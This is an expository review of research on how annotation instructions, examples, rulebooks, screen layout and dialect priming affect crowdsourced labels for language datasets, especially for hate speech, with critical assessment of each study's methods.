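The 2024 study is not independent evidence that pictures help. Its comparison of providers has the same 234 frames, the same three versions of the instructions and the same number of crowd workers as the earlier study. The researchers therefore appear to have reanalysed the earlier labels and added the reviewed ones. They labelled 4,050 frames for a separate analysis of review, but used only the instructions with pictures.

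The dissertation does not replicate the main finding either. Its chapter on instructions is based largely on the 2023 article, as Rädsch notes, and the newer chapters cover testing AI models on images. He now describes longer text as having "no measurable or even negative benefit". The claim of a negative benefit goes further than the original results, in which severe errors rose by a median of 0.4% and the overall difference was not significant.

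Both studies used a single collection of surgical images. Rädsch and colleagues explain that repeating the work with other images could have revealed the experiment to the companies, which might then have worked more carefully than usual. That reason is sensible, but the design doesn't show how well the result applies to other images, such as X-rays or street scenes.

### What applies to text

Rädsch and colleagues believe their findings apply to other fields and to crowdsourced annotation in general. This seems reasonable for their warning about length. A requester who needs comments or chatbot answers labelled can't assume extra paragraphs will make the labels more accurate, and should test the longer instructions on a sample before paying for the whole dataset.

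The study doesn't show that short instructions are enough for labelling text. Many people can recognise a scalpel with little help, but they can't guess which rude comments a company counts as hateful. A later section describes an experiment in which a full rulebook did change how often annotators agreed about hate speech.

The benefit of pictures is harder to transfer to text tasks. In the surgical task, the examples and the items were both pictures, so annotators could compare a shape in a frame with a shape on a slide. The nearest equivalent for text may be a real comment shown with its correct label and the reason for it. Rädsch and colleagues did not test such examples, and written examples brought no clear improvement in the claim-matching experiment. Annotators may also copy an example instead of applying the rule behind it.

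Severe errors also have no clear equivalent in descriptive labelling, where the requester has no reference label to check a rater's opinion against.

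## How annotators copy the examples in their instructions

Copying from examples is easiest to detect when annotators write the data themselves. Many benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing language models, consist of questions that crowd workers wrote after reading a task description and a few sample questions. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the sample questions with the finished data for 14 English-language benchmarks. They called patterns that spread from the instructions into the data "instruction bias".

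### Counting a pattern

Parmar and colleagues looked for one dominant pattern in each set of examples. They listed recurring sequences of two or more words, merged those with similar meanings or wording, and kept the most frequent. For instance, in MC-TACO, a benchmark that tests common sense about time, the instructions for questions about duration had three examples, all containing "how long did". The researchers widened this to "how long" followed by any auxiliary verb, such as "was" or "does", then searched the collected questions for matches.

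On average, 72.7% of the examples in a task's instructions shared the dominant pattern, which also appeared in 60.5% of the collected items. These averages count MC-TACO five times, once for each kind of question. Each kind had only two or three examples, all of which shared a pattern. If MC-TACO is counted once, the average for the examples falls to about 65%.

The table shows seven of the benchmarks.

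| Benchmark | Dominant pattern | Number of examples | Share of examples | Share of training items | Share of test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariQ | "Are/Would/Do you" | 18 | 72% | 85% | 89% |
| DROP | "How many yards/points/touchdowns", etc. | 10 | 70% | 63% | 63% |
| HybridQA | "Which is/did", etc. | 17 | 29% | 26% | 15% |
| MultiRC | "What is/did", etc. | 7 | 14% | 38% | 42% |
| Quoref | "What is the name", etc. | 11 | 36% | 57% | 60% |
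| ROPES | "Which is/did", etc. | 14 | 43% | 74% | 21% |
| WinoGrande | "because/so/but … the", etc. | 19 | 74% | 63% | 63% |

Workers can match a pattern in the examples without copying it. Only one of MultiRC's seven examples had the "What is" pattern, and workers probably used it so often because it is a common way to begin a question in English. Parmar and colleagues argue that the patterns don't simply reflect the tasks, because benchmarks for similar skills have different ones. They contrast "What is" in QASC with the pattern in HotpotQA, which also requires a model to combine several facts. But the HotpotQA pattern includes questions that begin with "What is" as well as "Which is", so the contrast is weaker than they suggest.

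### Questions written without examples

Quoref is a more convincing case because its pattern is more specific. The benchmark tests whether a model can work out which person or thing a passage refers to, with questions such as "What is the first name of the person who purchases a revolver?" Four of the 11 examples in the instructions asked for a name this way, as did 57% of the 19,399 training questions and 60% of the 2,418 test questions. The task didn't require this wording, since a worker could have tested the same skill by asking "Who bought the revolver?"

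To find out whether the examples were responsible, Parmar and colleagues asked ten graduate students in language processing to write five questions for Quoref and five about duration for MC-TACO. They collected questions using instructions with and without examples. "How long" appeared in 38% of the duration questions written without examples and 68% of those written with them. For Quoref, "What is the name" appeared in 8% of questions written without examples and 32% of those written with them. The students also used fewer distinct patterns when they had examples, four instead of ten for MC-TACO and five instead of nine for Quoref.

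This check is the paper's best evidence that examples cause copying, because the tasks stayed the same. But many matches in the MC-TACO data may not be copies, since over a third of the duration questions in the check used "how long" anyway. The check was also small, and Parmar and colleagues don't report whether the same students wrote both sets of questions or in what order. If they did, students who had already used the obvious wording may have avoided it the second time.

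Hansen and Søgaard (2021), in *Guideline Bias in Wizard-of-Oz Dialogues*, found similar copying among crowd workers. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to imagine being asked which films they "like", "love" or "prefer", and collected 40 replies for each verb. Workers were significantly more likely to use the verb they had just read. The experiment varied a word in a question, not an example, but real instructions seem to have had the same effect. They also examined CCPE-M, a collection of conversations in which trained assistants asked people about films. The assistants' guidelines used forms of "like" 20 times in 324 words, and the assistants used the word in their first turn in 72% of the conversations.

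### Effects on models

Parmar and colleagues trained models on seven of the benchmarks and compared their scores on test items with and without the dominant pattern. The scores are F1, which for written answers gives partial credit for overlap with the reference answer. For most benchmarks, they used smaller and larger versions of two language models, T5 and BART. For DROP, they used one model specialised for numerical questions and included its results in the averages for the smaller T5. The table shows the percentage by which the average score was lower on items without the pattern than on items with it.

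| Training data | Smaller T5 | Larger T5 | Smaller BART | Larger BART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only items with the pattern | 24.5% | 8.3% | 27.9% | 22.2% |
| All items | 7.1% | 2.6% | 10.5% | 10.4% |

The 24.5% figure is a fall from 55.9 to 42.2 points, and much of that fall comes from DROP. After training only on "How many" questions, the DROP model scored 75.7 on that kind of question and 31.8 on the others, perhaps because it had learned to answer everything with a number. After training on all the questions, it scored 78.9 on the others, so the earlier low score evidently came from not having seen questions like them, rather than from their being harder.

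The averages for the larger T5 leave out DROP. Without DROP, the smaller T5's gap is about 16% after training on patterned items and 10% after training on all the data. The larger T5 still did better, but size made almost no difference to BART's gap when it trained on all the data.

Some of the remaining gap may exist because the questions without the pattern are harder. On Quoref, the larger T5 scored 92.1 on questions with the pattern and 81.1 on those without it, whether it was trained on both kinds or only on questions with the pattern. If these identical figures are not an error in the published tables, more varied training data made no difference on Quoref.

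Instruction bias can also make a model look better than it is, because annotators usually write the test questions from the same instructions as the training questions. The smaller T5, trained on all of Quoref, scored 86.7 on questions with the pattern and 73.1 on the others. Because 60% of the test questions have the pattern, its overall score is about 81. If only 8% did, as in the questions that students wrote without examples, it would score about 74.

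Hansen and Søgaard measured how much the word "like" mattered to BERT, a model they trained on CCPE-M to recognise when someone expressed a preference. Its F1 score was 79.1 on the original test sentences. Replacing "like" with "love" barely changed the score, but "am out of this world passionate about" lowered it to 73.8. On film comments from Reddit, the score was 65.9. Training on data with some uses of "like" replaced by other phrases raised the Reddit score to 67.5, so the repeated word probably explains only a small part of the drop on Reddit.

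### Later models

The two T5 models had 220 million and 770 million parameters, far fewer than today's leading language models, so these percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Later studies suggest that larger models depend less on superficial patterns but still learn them. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze* (2024), Llama models lost less performance than BERT after training on data in which a superficial feature predicted the label. However, on one set of Yelp reviews, a Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters did worse than one with 7 billion.

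In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025), Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues tested three methods for training language models on examples or preferences, and found that performance often, but not always, fell when misleading patterns were more common in the training data. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) reports that mainstream models did significantly worse when a test item contained several misleading features instead of one. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026), however, links greater robustness to better mastery of the task. These studies concern misleading patterns in general, not ones that came from annotators' instructions.

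Language models can also copy examples when they write the data. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave three models from 2023 almost the same instructions that crowd workers had received for SNLI, a benchmark of sentence pairs. For each photo caption, the writer had to produce one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The Llama model used the word "Someone" 4,092 times, always in sentences that might be true, and the prompt's example of such a sentence contained the same word.

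Proebsting and Poliak then trained classifiers to guess which of the three kinds a sentence was without seeing the caption. The classifiers were right 72% of the time for the crowd workers' sentences and 86–96% for the models', compared with about a third for random guessing. Not all the giveaway words came from the examples, but replacing crowd workers with these models would have made the data more predictable.

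### Writing tasks and judging tasks

When annotators copy the examples in their instructions, the data they write is less varied. This could affect chatbots too, since people write sample answers to train them, as contractors did for InstructGPT. If every example in the instructions began by restating the user's question, annotators might begin their answers the same way, and the chatbot could learn to do so too.

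In a judging task, the comments or answers already exist, so copying can't change their wording, but an example may still anchor the annotator's decision. The annotator then considers how closely an item resembles the example rather than whether it meets the definition. If every example of a toxic comment contains swearing, annotators might overlook a politely worded threat. They would tend to make the same mistake, so high agreement would hide it.

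Hansen and Søgaard raise a similar possibility for annotators who mark the grammar of sentences. If the guidelines concentrate on one unusual construction, annotators may agree about it more often but also start to see it in sentences that only resemble it. Hansen and Søgaard did not measure this effect. Examples can also improve judgements, as the captioned pictures seem to have done for surgical images, so the possibility of anchoring isn't a reason to remove examples.

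### Giving annotators different examples

Parmar and colleagues recommend making examples more diverse. One way is to keep a pool of varied examples, add to it as new questions come in, and show each annotator a different random sample. Annotators might still copy what they see, but they would copy different things, so the dataset as a whole would be more varied. The researchers did not test this idea.

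A long list of examples did not alone prevent copying. ClariQ had 18 examples and Quoref had 11, and in both cases the pattern was more common in the collected data than in the examples. This doesn't show that longer lists make copying worse, because a pattern found in all of a task's two or three examples can't become more common in the data, and the patterns in HybridQA and WinoGrande became less common despite their long lists. The variety of the examples probably matters more than their number.

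Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki (2017), in *Understanding Task Design Trade-offs in Crowdsourced Paraphrase Collection*, varied the examples directly. They had Mechanical Turk workers reword 20 questions about university courses and collected 200 paraphrases for each version of the task. They checked whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning and scored how much its wording differed from the original.

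| Version of the task | Variety of wording | Paraphrases with the correct meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that changed only words | 55 | 90% |
| No examples | 63 | 84% |
| Examples that changed words and sentence structure | 68 | 74% |
| As above, but rewording other workers' paraphrases | 74 | 68% |

Workers imitated the kind of change they saw in the examples. More ambitious examples led to more varied writing than simple ones, but also to more mistakes. A bonus for original paraphrases made little difference (the variety score was 69), so changing the examples may work better than paying people to be creative.

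The last version in the table is the closest to a growing pool of examples, because workers built on what others had written. Correctness dropped, though not by a statistically significant amount. Jiang and colleagues still recommend checking paraphrases against the original sentence, because errors can build up along the chain. Requesters should likewise check new questions before adding them to a pool.

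A growing pool of examples could also strengthen the pattern it is meant to weaken. If Quoref had used a pool of questions chosen at random from its workers' submissions, about 57% of the examples would have asked for a name, instead of 36%. Requesters therefore need to choose varied examples, and software can help. In *LINGO*, Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe a tool that displays repeated words and overlap between instructions and data. They tested it with people writing instructions for language models, not for crowd workers.

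*Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data* (2024) describes research in which continually changing the pool of examples made language models' output more varied without reducing its quality. Taskmaster-1, a collection of conversations about tasks such as booking film tickets, offers a partial comparison for people. Its creators used two sets of guidelines to reduce bias. For film tickets, one set listed the film first, then the city and the theatre, and the other reversed the order.

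Hansen and Søgaard found that people mentioned the film before the city in 75% of conversations under the first set of guidelines and 57% under the second. But the film came before the theatre in 88% and 86% of conversations, and the city came before the theatre in 90% and 92%. Reversing the guidelines had a clear effect on only one of the three pairs. People may have conversational habits that varied instructions don't easily change.

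In judging tasks, giving annotators different examples could also reduce agreement. If only one of two annotators has seen a sarcastic insult marked as toxic, they may judge the next one differently. A majority vote could correct some mistakes that everyone would have made with the same examples, but annotators would also be applying different versions of the rule. For prescriptive labelling, a sensible compromise would be to give everyone the same definition and the same examples of difficult cases, and vary only the routine examples.

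## Personal judgement or a rulebook for labelling hate speech

A requester can ask annotators what they think of a post or whether it breaks a rule, and for hate speech the answers often differ. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues named these approaches descriptive and prescriptive labelling and compared them in an experiment in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021).

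### Three sets of instructions for the same tweets

Röttger's team recruited 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 tweets, in the same order, as hateful or not hateful. The tweets came from a collection that other researchers had published in 2017 with labels from three annotators. Röttger's team wanted posts that people would disagree about, so every tweet they used had split the original annotators two to one. In half of the tweets, the majority had seen hate speech.

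All three groups had to imagine coming across the post on social media. The rest of the instructions differed.

| Group | Question | Further instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | Give your own opinion and disregard what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Hate speech is abusive and targets a protected group, such as women, or people for belonging to one | 72.5% | 0.15 |
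| Full rulebook | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Be objective, disregard your own feelings, and follow a link to detailed criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement in the own-judgement group, calculated from the kappa. The rulebook group agreed far more often, and the difference was statistically significant.

The detailed criteria were behind a link, and survey research suggests that many people would leave them unread. The high agreement implies that most of this group opened them. Good pay may have helped, since every worker earned at least £16 an hour.

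### How much detail a rule needs

The annotators given the short definition agreed with each other no more than those who gave their own opinions. Annotators within each group also tended to disagree about the same posts. Röttger and colleagues conclude that annotators with little instruction fall back on their personal views.

The definition leaves annotators to decide whether a crude joke is "abusive", whether a slur between friends "targets" anyone, and which groups count as protected. *Antisemitic Messages*, a guide to labelling tweets, reports that a definition of antisemitism worked for classifying online messages once researchers had spelled out its implications, such as which stereotypes it covered.

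The comparison is flawed because only the rulebook group read the sentence about disregarding their feelings. That sentence probably didn't raise kappa from 0.15 to 0.78 by itself, but a fourth group given the short definition and the same sentence would have isolated its effect. The experiment also tested nothing between a one-sentence definition and the full guidelines, so it doesn't show how long a rulebook should be. In the surgical experiment, more than doubling the text made no clear difference until the researchers added pictures. The benefit of extra text probably depends on whether it settles the cases that annotators meet.

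The gap would be smaller on ordinary posts. Röttger and colleagues point out that annotators given minimal guidelines can agree very closely when a dataset contains only clear cases.

Written rules don't guarantee agreement either. In *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Nature Language Understanding* (2025), three annotators relabelled posts using the United Nations definition of hate speech and written standards for separating three classes. Their agreement was 0.52 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure similar to kappa. Agreement in the same study was higher for whether a writer supported or opposed something (0.68) and for sentiment about a topic (0.71).

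### The case for a rulebook

Supporters of prescriptive labelling argue from what the requester needs. A social media company, for example, wants a model that applies its content policy to every post, regardless of annotators' personal opinions.

Rules also make disagreement useful. If two annotators label a post differently, either one of them has misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines don't cover the case. The company can retrain the annotator or rewrite the rule.

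The other advantage of written rules is that outsiders can read them and object to them. When a model is trained on unexplained opinions, outsiders have no such rules to examine. But they can examine written rules only if the rules are published. Röttger and colleagues mention the 300-page guidelines for Facebook's moderators, which a whistleblower shared in March 2021.

*HateDay* (2024) used the approach on a large scale. It hired 36 annotators, three for each language or country, and told them to keep strictly to extensive guidelines. After practising on 100 posts, each team labelled 20,000 random tweets. All three annotators agreed on 93.4% of tweets overall. This is less impressive than the rulebook group's similar figure, because most tweets on an ordinary day are presumably harmless and easy to agree on.

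Rulebooks are hard to write because the requester has to know the subject and the data, and choose whose view of hate speech the rules will reflect. If the people targeted by hate speech have no part in that choice, the rules may not account for them. Annotators can also apply the rules with prejudice, including prejudice about dialect, which the next section covers.

Even legal definitions of hate speech are open to interpretation. For *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), experts read the Greek, Italian and UK laws and judged whether tweets were hate speech that a court could punish. The paper argues that conflicting expert opinions can all be correct and that a dataset should keep them, which is a descriptive conclusion even though the task has unusually formal rules.

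### The case for personal judgement

Supporters of descriptive labelling reply that there is no single correct answer to whether a post is hateful, so a dataset that gives one loses information. They treat labels as a detailed opinion survey. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which young adults and people who identify as LGBTQ+ were more likely than others to rate random social media comments as toxic. They also cite a study of eight countries, where people differed widely about how harmful sexually explicit language was but everywhere considered support for mass murder very harmful. A majority vote would hide this difference in agreement.

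Developers can use the full range of annotators' opinions to train a model that predicts what share of people would object to a post, or how a panel with a particular mix of backgrounds would judge it. A platform could then estimate how acceptable its users would find its decisions.

Descriptive labelling, like a survey, requires the requester to decide which population the annotators should represent, and it may need dozens or hundreds of people for each post. One project collected opinions from 641 people, but on only 15 posts. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a review of hate speech datasets, accordingly describes diverse crowds as better suited to descriptive labelling and small, selected groups as better suited to prescriptive labelling.

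Mistakes are also harder to find without a rule. If 19 people call a post harmless and one calls it hateful, the requester can't easily tell whether that person holds a minority view or clicked the wrong button.

### When the requester doesn't choose

Röttger and colleagues don't consider either approach better in general, but they object to datasets that follow neither. They reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse, and two did not clearly fit either approach. One was the 2017 collection from which they took their tweets. Its annotators had a brief definition and an explanatory paragraph, but had to judge matters such as the writer's intent. The other had 11 criteria for hate speech, including the use of a "problematic" hashtag, but left unclear what makes a hashtag problematic.

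Suppose 30% of possible annotators would call a post hateful, and the requester takes the majority vote of three chosen at random. The result will be "hateful" about 22% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216). Two posts that divide people in the same way can therefore get opposite labels.

A company can't use such labels to enforce its policy, because nobody told the annotators what the policy was. A researcher studying opinions can't tell which annotators gave their own view and which guessed what the requester wanted, and majority voting removes most of the disagreement anyway.

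*Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine* (Zhu and Rzeszotarski, 2024) describes a mismatch between the freedom a requester intends annotators to have and the freedom they actually have. Its example is data for detecting toxic comments. People's ideas of toxicity vary with their background and politics, but a platform must eventually decide whether to remove a comment. The requester may blame the resulting inconsistency on careless annotators and hire new ones, when the task itself needs changing.

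A requester who has chosen a rulebook still has to ask annotators the right question. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people label things differently when asked about a fact than when asked whether something violates a rule based on that fact. Models trained on the factual labels made additional errors when judging violations. A company could therefore make mistakes if it asks only whether a post contains a slur and treats every "yes" as a breach of its policy.

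### One tweet under different instructions

A tweet from the tutorial Kern and colleagues gave their annotators shows how the approaches work. It begins "Why no boycott of the racist 'redskins'?" and supports a campaign to rename Washington's American football team. "Redskins", the team's name at the time, is a slur for Native Americans.

When the instructions ask for personal judgement, one person might feel the slur is hurtful whoever uses it and answer yes. Another might notice that the writer objects to the name and answer no. Both have done what the requester asked. If six out of 20 people answer yes, the requester records that 30% found the tweet hateful and doesn't have to decide who was right.

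Under the short definition, the answer is probably no, because the writer is attacking a football team and not a protected group. But someone who thinks repeating the slur is abusive to Native Americans could answer yes without breaking the rule.

Under the written rules in Kern's tutorial, this tweet is offensive language only, because a tweet that discusses someone else's hate speech may contain hateful terms without being hate speech. If an annotator marks it as hate speech, the requester can point to the rule they missed.

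Other guidelines might not settle how to label the tweet. In *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026), two of the principles annotators worked from were that accusing someone of being hateful is not hate unless other degrading elements accompany it, and that slurs often indicate hate. The tweet is an accusation that quotes a slur, so annotators would have to decide whether a quoted slur counts as degrading. A requester who discovered this in a trial could add a sentence about quoted slurs.

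### The same rules on different screens

The earlier example of how screen layout affects labels came from an experiment by Kern and colleagues, who took their tweets from the same 2017 collection. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received three sets of labels in each of the five arrangements. The researchers then trained versions of BERT on the labels from each arrangement and tested them on labels from all five. The last two columns give the models' balanced accuracy.

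| Arrangement | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
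| All tweets for offensive, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

Annotators gave both labels least often when the questions shared a screen. Kern and colleagues suspect this is the usual arrangement because it needs fewer clicks. Some people may have ticked one box and moved on, although they could tick both. Seeing the options together may also have made the difference between them seem larger. The hate speech button always came first on that screen, so the experiment can't separate these explanations from an effect of button order.

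The order of the questions also mattered. In three of the four comparisons, annotators gave a label less often when its question came second. The largest drop, from 59.0% to 54.4%, was for offensive language after annotators had already labelled all their tweets for hate speech. Kern and colleagues suspect tiredness but did not test for it.

In an earlier experiment by several of the same researchers, asking about hate speech second instead of first reduced the share of items labelled as hate speech from 46.6% to 39.3%. In the later experiment, the drop was only 1.4 percentage points. A requester therefore can't use the size of the effect in one project to correct the labels in another.

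The models differed more in how they labelled particular tweets than in accuracy. For offensive language, the predictions of the four models trained on separate questions agreed closely, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.90. Their agreement with the model trained on the one-screen labels was lower, at 0.68 to 0.75. For hate speech, the alphas between all five models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84.

However, the models did not do better on test labels collected with the same arrangement as their training labels, which they should have done if each arrangement had taught a distinct idea of hate speech. Kern and colleagues found no arrangement clearly superior and suggest using several within a project. That would stop one screen design from shaping the whole dataset, but it could also add disagreement that a prescriptive requester doesn't want.

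Survey research has found that the wording and order of questions affect answers about opinions more than answers about facts. Descriptive labels, which record annotators' personal judgement, may therefore be more affected by the design of the annotation screen than labels made with a detailed rulebook, though neither experiment tested this.

### Judgements that change

Later studies raise another difficulty for descriptive labelling, which is that the same person's opinion can vary. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) reports that one annotator noticed they tended to give texts lower subjectivity scores after several highly subjective ones in a row. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so some of their disagreement may have come from what they had just read. This is one person's impression, but it fits the order effects that the paper cites from other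 labelling tasks.

Röttger's annotators all saw the tweets in the same order, so differences in order can't explain their disagreements. But the fixed order could have led a whole group towards the same answer on some posts.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured consistency more directly. Two annotators labelled passages from research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and unknowingly judged 80 items twice. One kept the same label for 61 items and the other for 67. The study had only two annotators, and the task was very different from labelling hate speech. Still, if people change their minds on 16–24% of items, some apparent differences between annotators would disappear or reverse if they repeated the task on another day. Repeating a few posts would help a descriptive requester estimate how much of the disagreement comes from this inconsistency.

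The way a requester asks for an opinion can also change it. In *Activating the Annotator* (2026), 60 people who received instructions designed to draw on their lived experience gave an average harm rating of 3.12, compared with 2.78 in a control group of 44. The lived-experience group's labels also varied more, with an entropy (a measure of variety) of 2.05 bits compared with 1.88. The ratings alone don't show whether the instructions brought out views that the control group also held but did not express, or encouraged people to look for harm.

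Patterns of disagreement may not carry over to other projects either. *Who and What?* (2026) examined how annotators' characteristics and the words in a text affected labels, and found only one effect that the datasets it compared had in common. A platform that wants to know what its users find hateful probably needs to ask them about posts from that platform.

### Agreement and obedience

In prescriptive labelling, the requester wants annotators to follow a document, so a kappa of 0.78 among 20 people is useful even if it shows only that they did. Giving annotators criteria doesn't guarantee agreement, since the short-definition group also had criteria and agreed hardly more than chance would predict. High agreement on disputed posts is therefore good evidence that a rulebook is clear enough for strangers to apply in the same way.

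The sceptic is right that agreement doesn't show whether the annotators applied the guidelines correctly, as with the raters who always chose the longer answer. Röttger and colleagues reported only agreement and did not compare the labels with reference labels. But they published the guidelines and all the annotators' labels, so someone else could have experts in the guidelines label the 200 tweets and use those labels to calculate each group's accuracy.

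Annotators could also record which rule they applied to each item, as *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) recommends. Ordinary labelling doesn't capture this. If an annotator marked the tweet about the football team as hate speech and cited a rule about slurs, the requester would know that the annotator had overlooked the exception for discussing other people's hate speech.

Neither check can show that the rule is good. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found cases where annotators agreed strongly but their labels were heavily biased, and others where they disagreed often but showed no marked bias overall. The paper describes the first kind as less important because those biases were not widespread among annotators. A rulebook could make such a bias widespread by requiring everyone to apply it.

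Personal judgements are useful for testing a rulebook. A company could train its model on labels made with the rulebook and separately ask people from groups targeted by hate speech whether they find a sample of posts hateful. If most Native American readers found the football tweet hateful, the company would have a reason to reconsider its exception for quoted slurs, even though its annotators had applied it correctly.

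## Telling annotators about dialect before they judge tweets

Annotators told to label insults as offensive still have to recognise an insult, and they may misjudge text in a dialect they don't speak. African American English (AAE) is a set of dialects with their own grammar and vocabulary, common among African Americans but not limited to them. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) give the example "I saw his ass yesterday", which in AAE can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". Perspective API, a widely used tool for scoring toxicity, rated the first sentence 95% toxic and the second 6%. The crowd workers who labelled its training data had no information about who wrote the text.

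Sap and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two datasets, then tested whether annotators would judge tweets differently if they knew the dialect.

### Dialect and offensive labels

One dataset was the 2017 collection that Röttger's and Kern's teams also used, and the other was a larger collection from 2018. Sap and colleagues used software to estimate how likely each tweet was to be in AAE, compared the estimates with the crowd workers' labels, and trained a classifier on each dataset. In the table, a false alarm is a tweet that got the label from the classifier but not from the annotators. White-aligned English is the software's category for language typical of mostly white neighbourhoods.

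| Dataset and label | Tweets | Correlation between AAE and the label | False alarms, AAE | False alarms, white-aligned English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, "offensive" | 24,783 | 0.42 | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| 2018, "abusive" | 99,996 | 0.35 | 26.0% | 4.5% |

A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have missed the problem. The 2017 classifier matched the annotators on 94.3% of AAE tweets and 87.5% of white-aligned ones, probably because annotators had called most of the AAE tweets offensive. The false alarm rates were also calculated as if the annotators' labels were correct. A harmless tweet that both the annotators and the classifier misjudged counted as a correct prediction, so the true rates could be higher.

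The correlations don't prove that annotators were biased, because the 2017 researchers searched for tweets using a list of hate speech terms, and the AAE tweets they found may have been unusually offensive. Sap and colleagues therefore ran the classifiers on tweets that hadn't been selected for hateful words. The 2017 classifier gave AAE tweets an average 38.7% probability of being offensive, compared with 18.5% for white-aligned tweets. Among users who reported their own race, the averages were 20.0% for African Americans and 13.5% for white people.

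Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in the other. Even if they are right, the classifier could have learned the difference from how the researchers collected the tweets rather than from annotators' mistakes. An experiment that keeps the tweets the same and changes only the instructions can test more directly how annotators contribute to the difference.

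### What each group was told

Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets with a mix of dialects and labels from the two datasets. In each of three groups, five Mechanical Turk workers judged each tweet, and nobody worked in more than one group.

| Group | Workers | What the screen said about an AAE tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 110 | A Twitter user wrote it |
| Dialect priming | 143 | An AI system thinks it is in African American English |
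| Race priming | 81 | The author is likely Black or African American |

The two primed groups also read a note saying that certain words, such as the n-word and the suffix "-ass", are usually less toxic when a minority uses them. The dialect group's version called these examples harmless in AAE, and the race group's version called them harmless when Black people say them. Workers could tick a box if the AI system's guess seemed wrong, but the paper doesn't report how often they did.

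Everyone said whether each tweet seemed offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. Their answers for AAE tweets follow.

| Group | Offensive to anyone: yes | Maybe | No | Offensive to you: yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42.5% | 25.1% | 32.3% | 26.9% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Dialect priming | 33.1% | 22.7% | 44.1% | 23.2% | 12.8% | 64.0% |
| Race priming | 30.1% | 28.4% | 41.4% | 18.0% | 15.0% | 67.0% |

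Sap and colleagues scored "no" as 0, "maybe" as 0.5 and "yes" as 1. The mean score for "offensive to anyone" fell from 0.55 in the control group to 0.44 in both primed groups. The primed groups had the same mean because race priming produced fewer "yes" answers but more "maybe" answers than dialect priming. The mean for "offensive to you" was 0.33 in the control group, about 0.30 with dialect priming and 0.25 with race priming, and only the drop with race priming was significant.

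### Fewer offensive labels and better labels

The experiment had no reference labels, so it doesn't show whether the primed workers were more accurate. Suppose AAE speakers would find 25 of 100 tweets offensive, and unprimed annotators flag 43, including all 25. If priming reduces the number to 33, the ten tweets no longer flagged could all be false alarms, or they could all be tweets that AAE speakers find offensive. The published percentages would be the same in both cases.

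Reference labels would also mean something different for each question. For "offensive to you", workers give a descriptive label of their own reaction, which only they can judge, so a lower score means that they felt or reported less offence. For "offensive to anyone", they predict other people's reactions, which researchers could check with a survey. If workers take "anyone" literally, though, they could label almost any tweet with a swear word offensive, whatever the author's dialect.

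The paper reports the effect of priming only for AAE tweets. If the primed groups were also less likely to call white-aligned tweets offensive, priming may have made people more lenient overall without reducing the gap between dialects.

The small number of workers is another weakness. The 81 people in the race-priming group made 6,755 judgements, an average of 83 each, so a few lenient workers could have lowered the group's score. Sap and colleagues compared the means with a t test and mention no adjustment for repeated judgements by the same person. They also don't say whether they assigned workers to groups at random. Both primed groups gave clearly lower ratings when asked whether a tweet could offend anyone, which makes a chance result less likely, but the reported significance is probably overstated.

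Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on labels from the primed annotators, so the effect on a model is unknown. A classifier that receives only the text can't use what annotators knew about the author. It has to treat a sentence the same way even when it is friendly from one person and hateful from another.

### A fact, a rule and a hint

The priming combined a fact about the tweet with a rule about particular words, so a worker could ignore the dialect and just apply the rule that "-ass" is harmless. The instructions for the race group also had worked examples that named each author's race. They included two tweets by Black authors, one with the "-ass" usage and one with the n-word, both marked as not toxic. Annotators may have copied these examples, as in the writing tasks described earlier.

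The same instructions warned that workers whose answers were "very different from what we're looking for" might get fewer tasks in future. Workers had just read what the researchers thought about these words, so they had a financial reason to agree. A researcher could separate the effects of the dialect label and the note about words by giving one group only the label, another only the note, a third both and a fourth neither.

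A prescriptive requester may not need to know which part worked. If the policy is that "his ass" isn't offensive in AAE, the requester can write that down. But the note is a problem for a descriptive requester, because it suggests an opinion to annotators who are supposed to give their own.

Another possible explanation, raised by Sap and colleagues, is that some workers did not want to seem prejudiced. The race-priming screen mentioned the tweet author's likely race just before workers judged the tweet, and only workers who saw it reported significantly less personal offence. That result could reflect a wish to look unprejudiced or a sincere change of mind.

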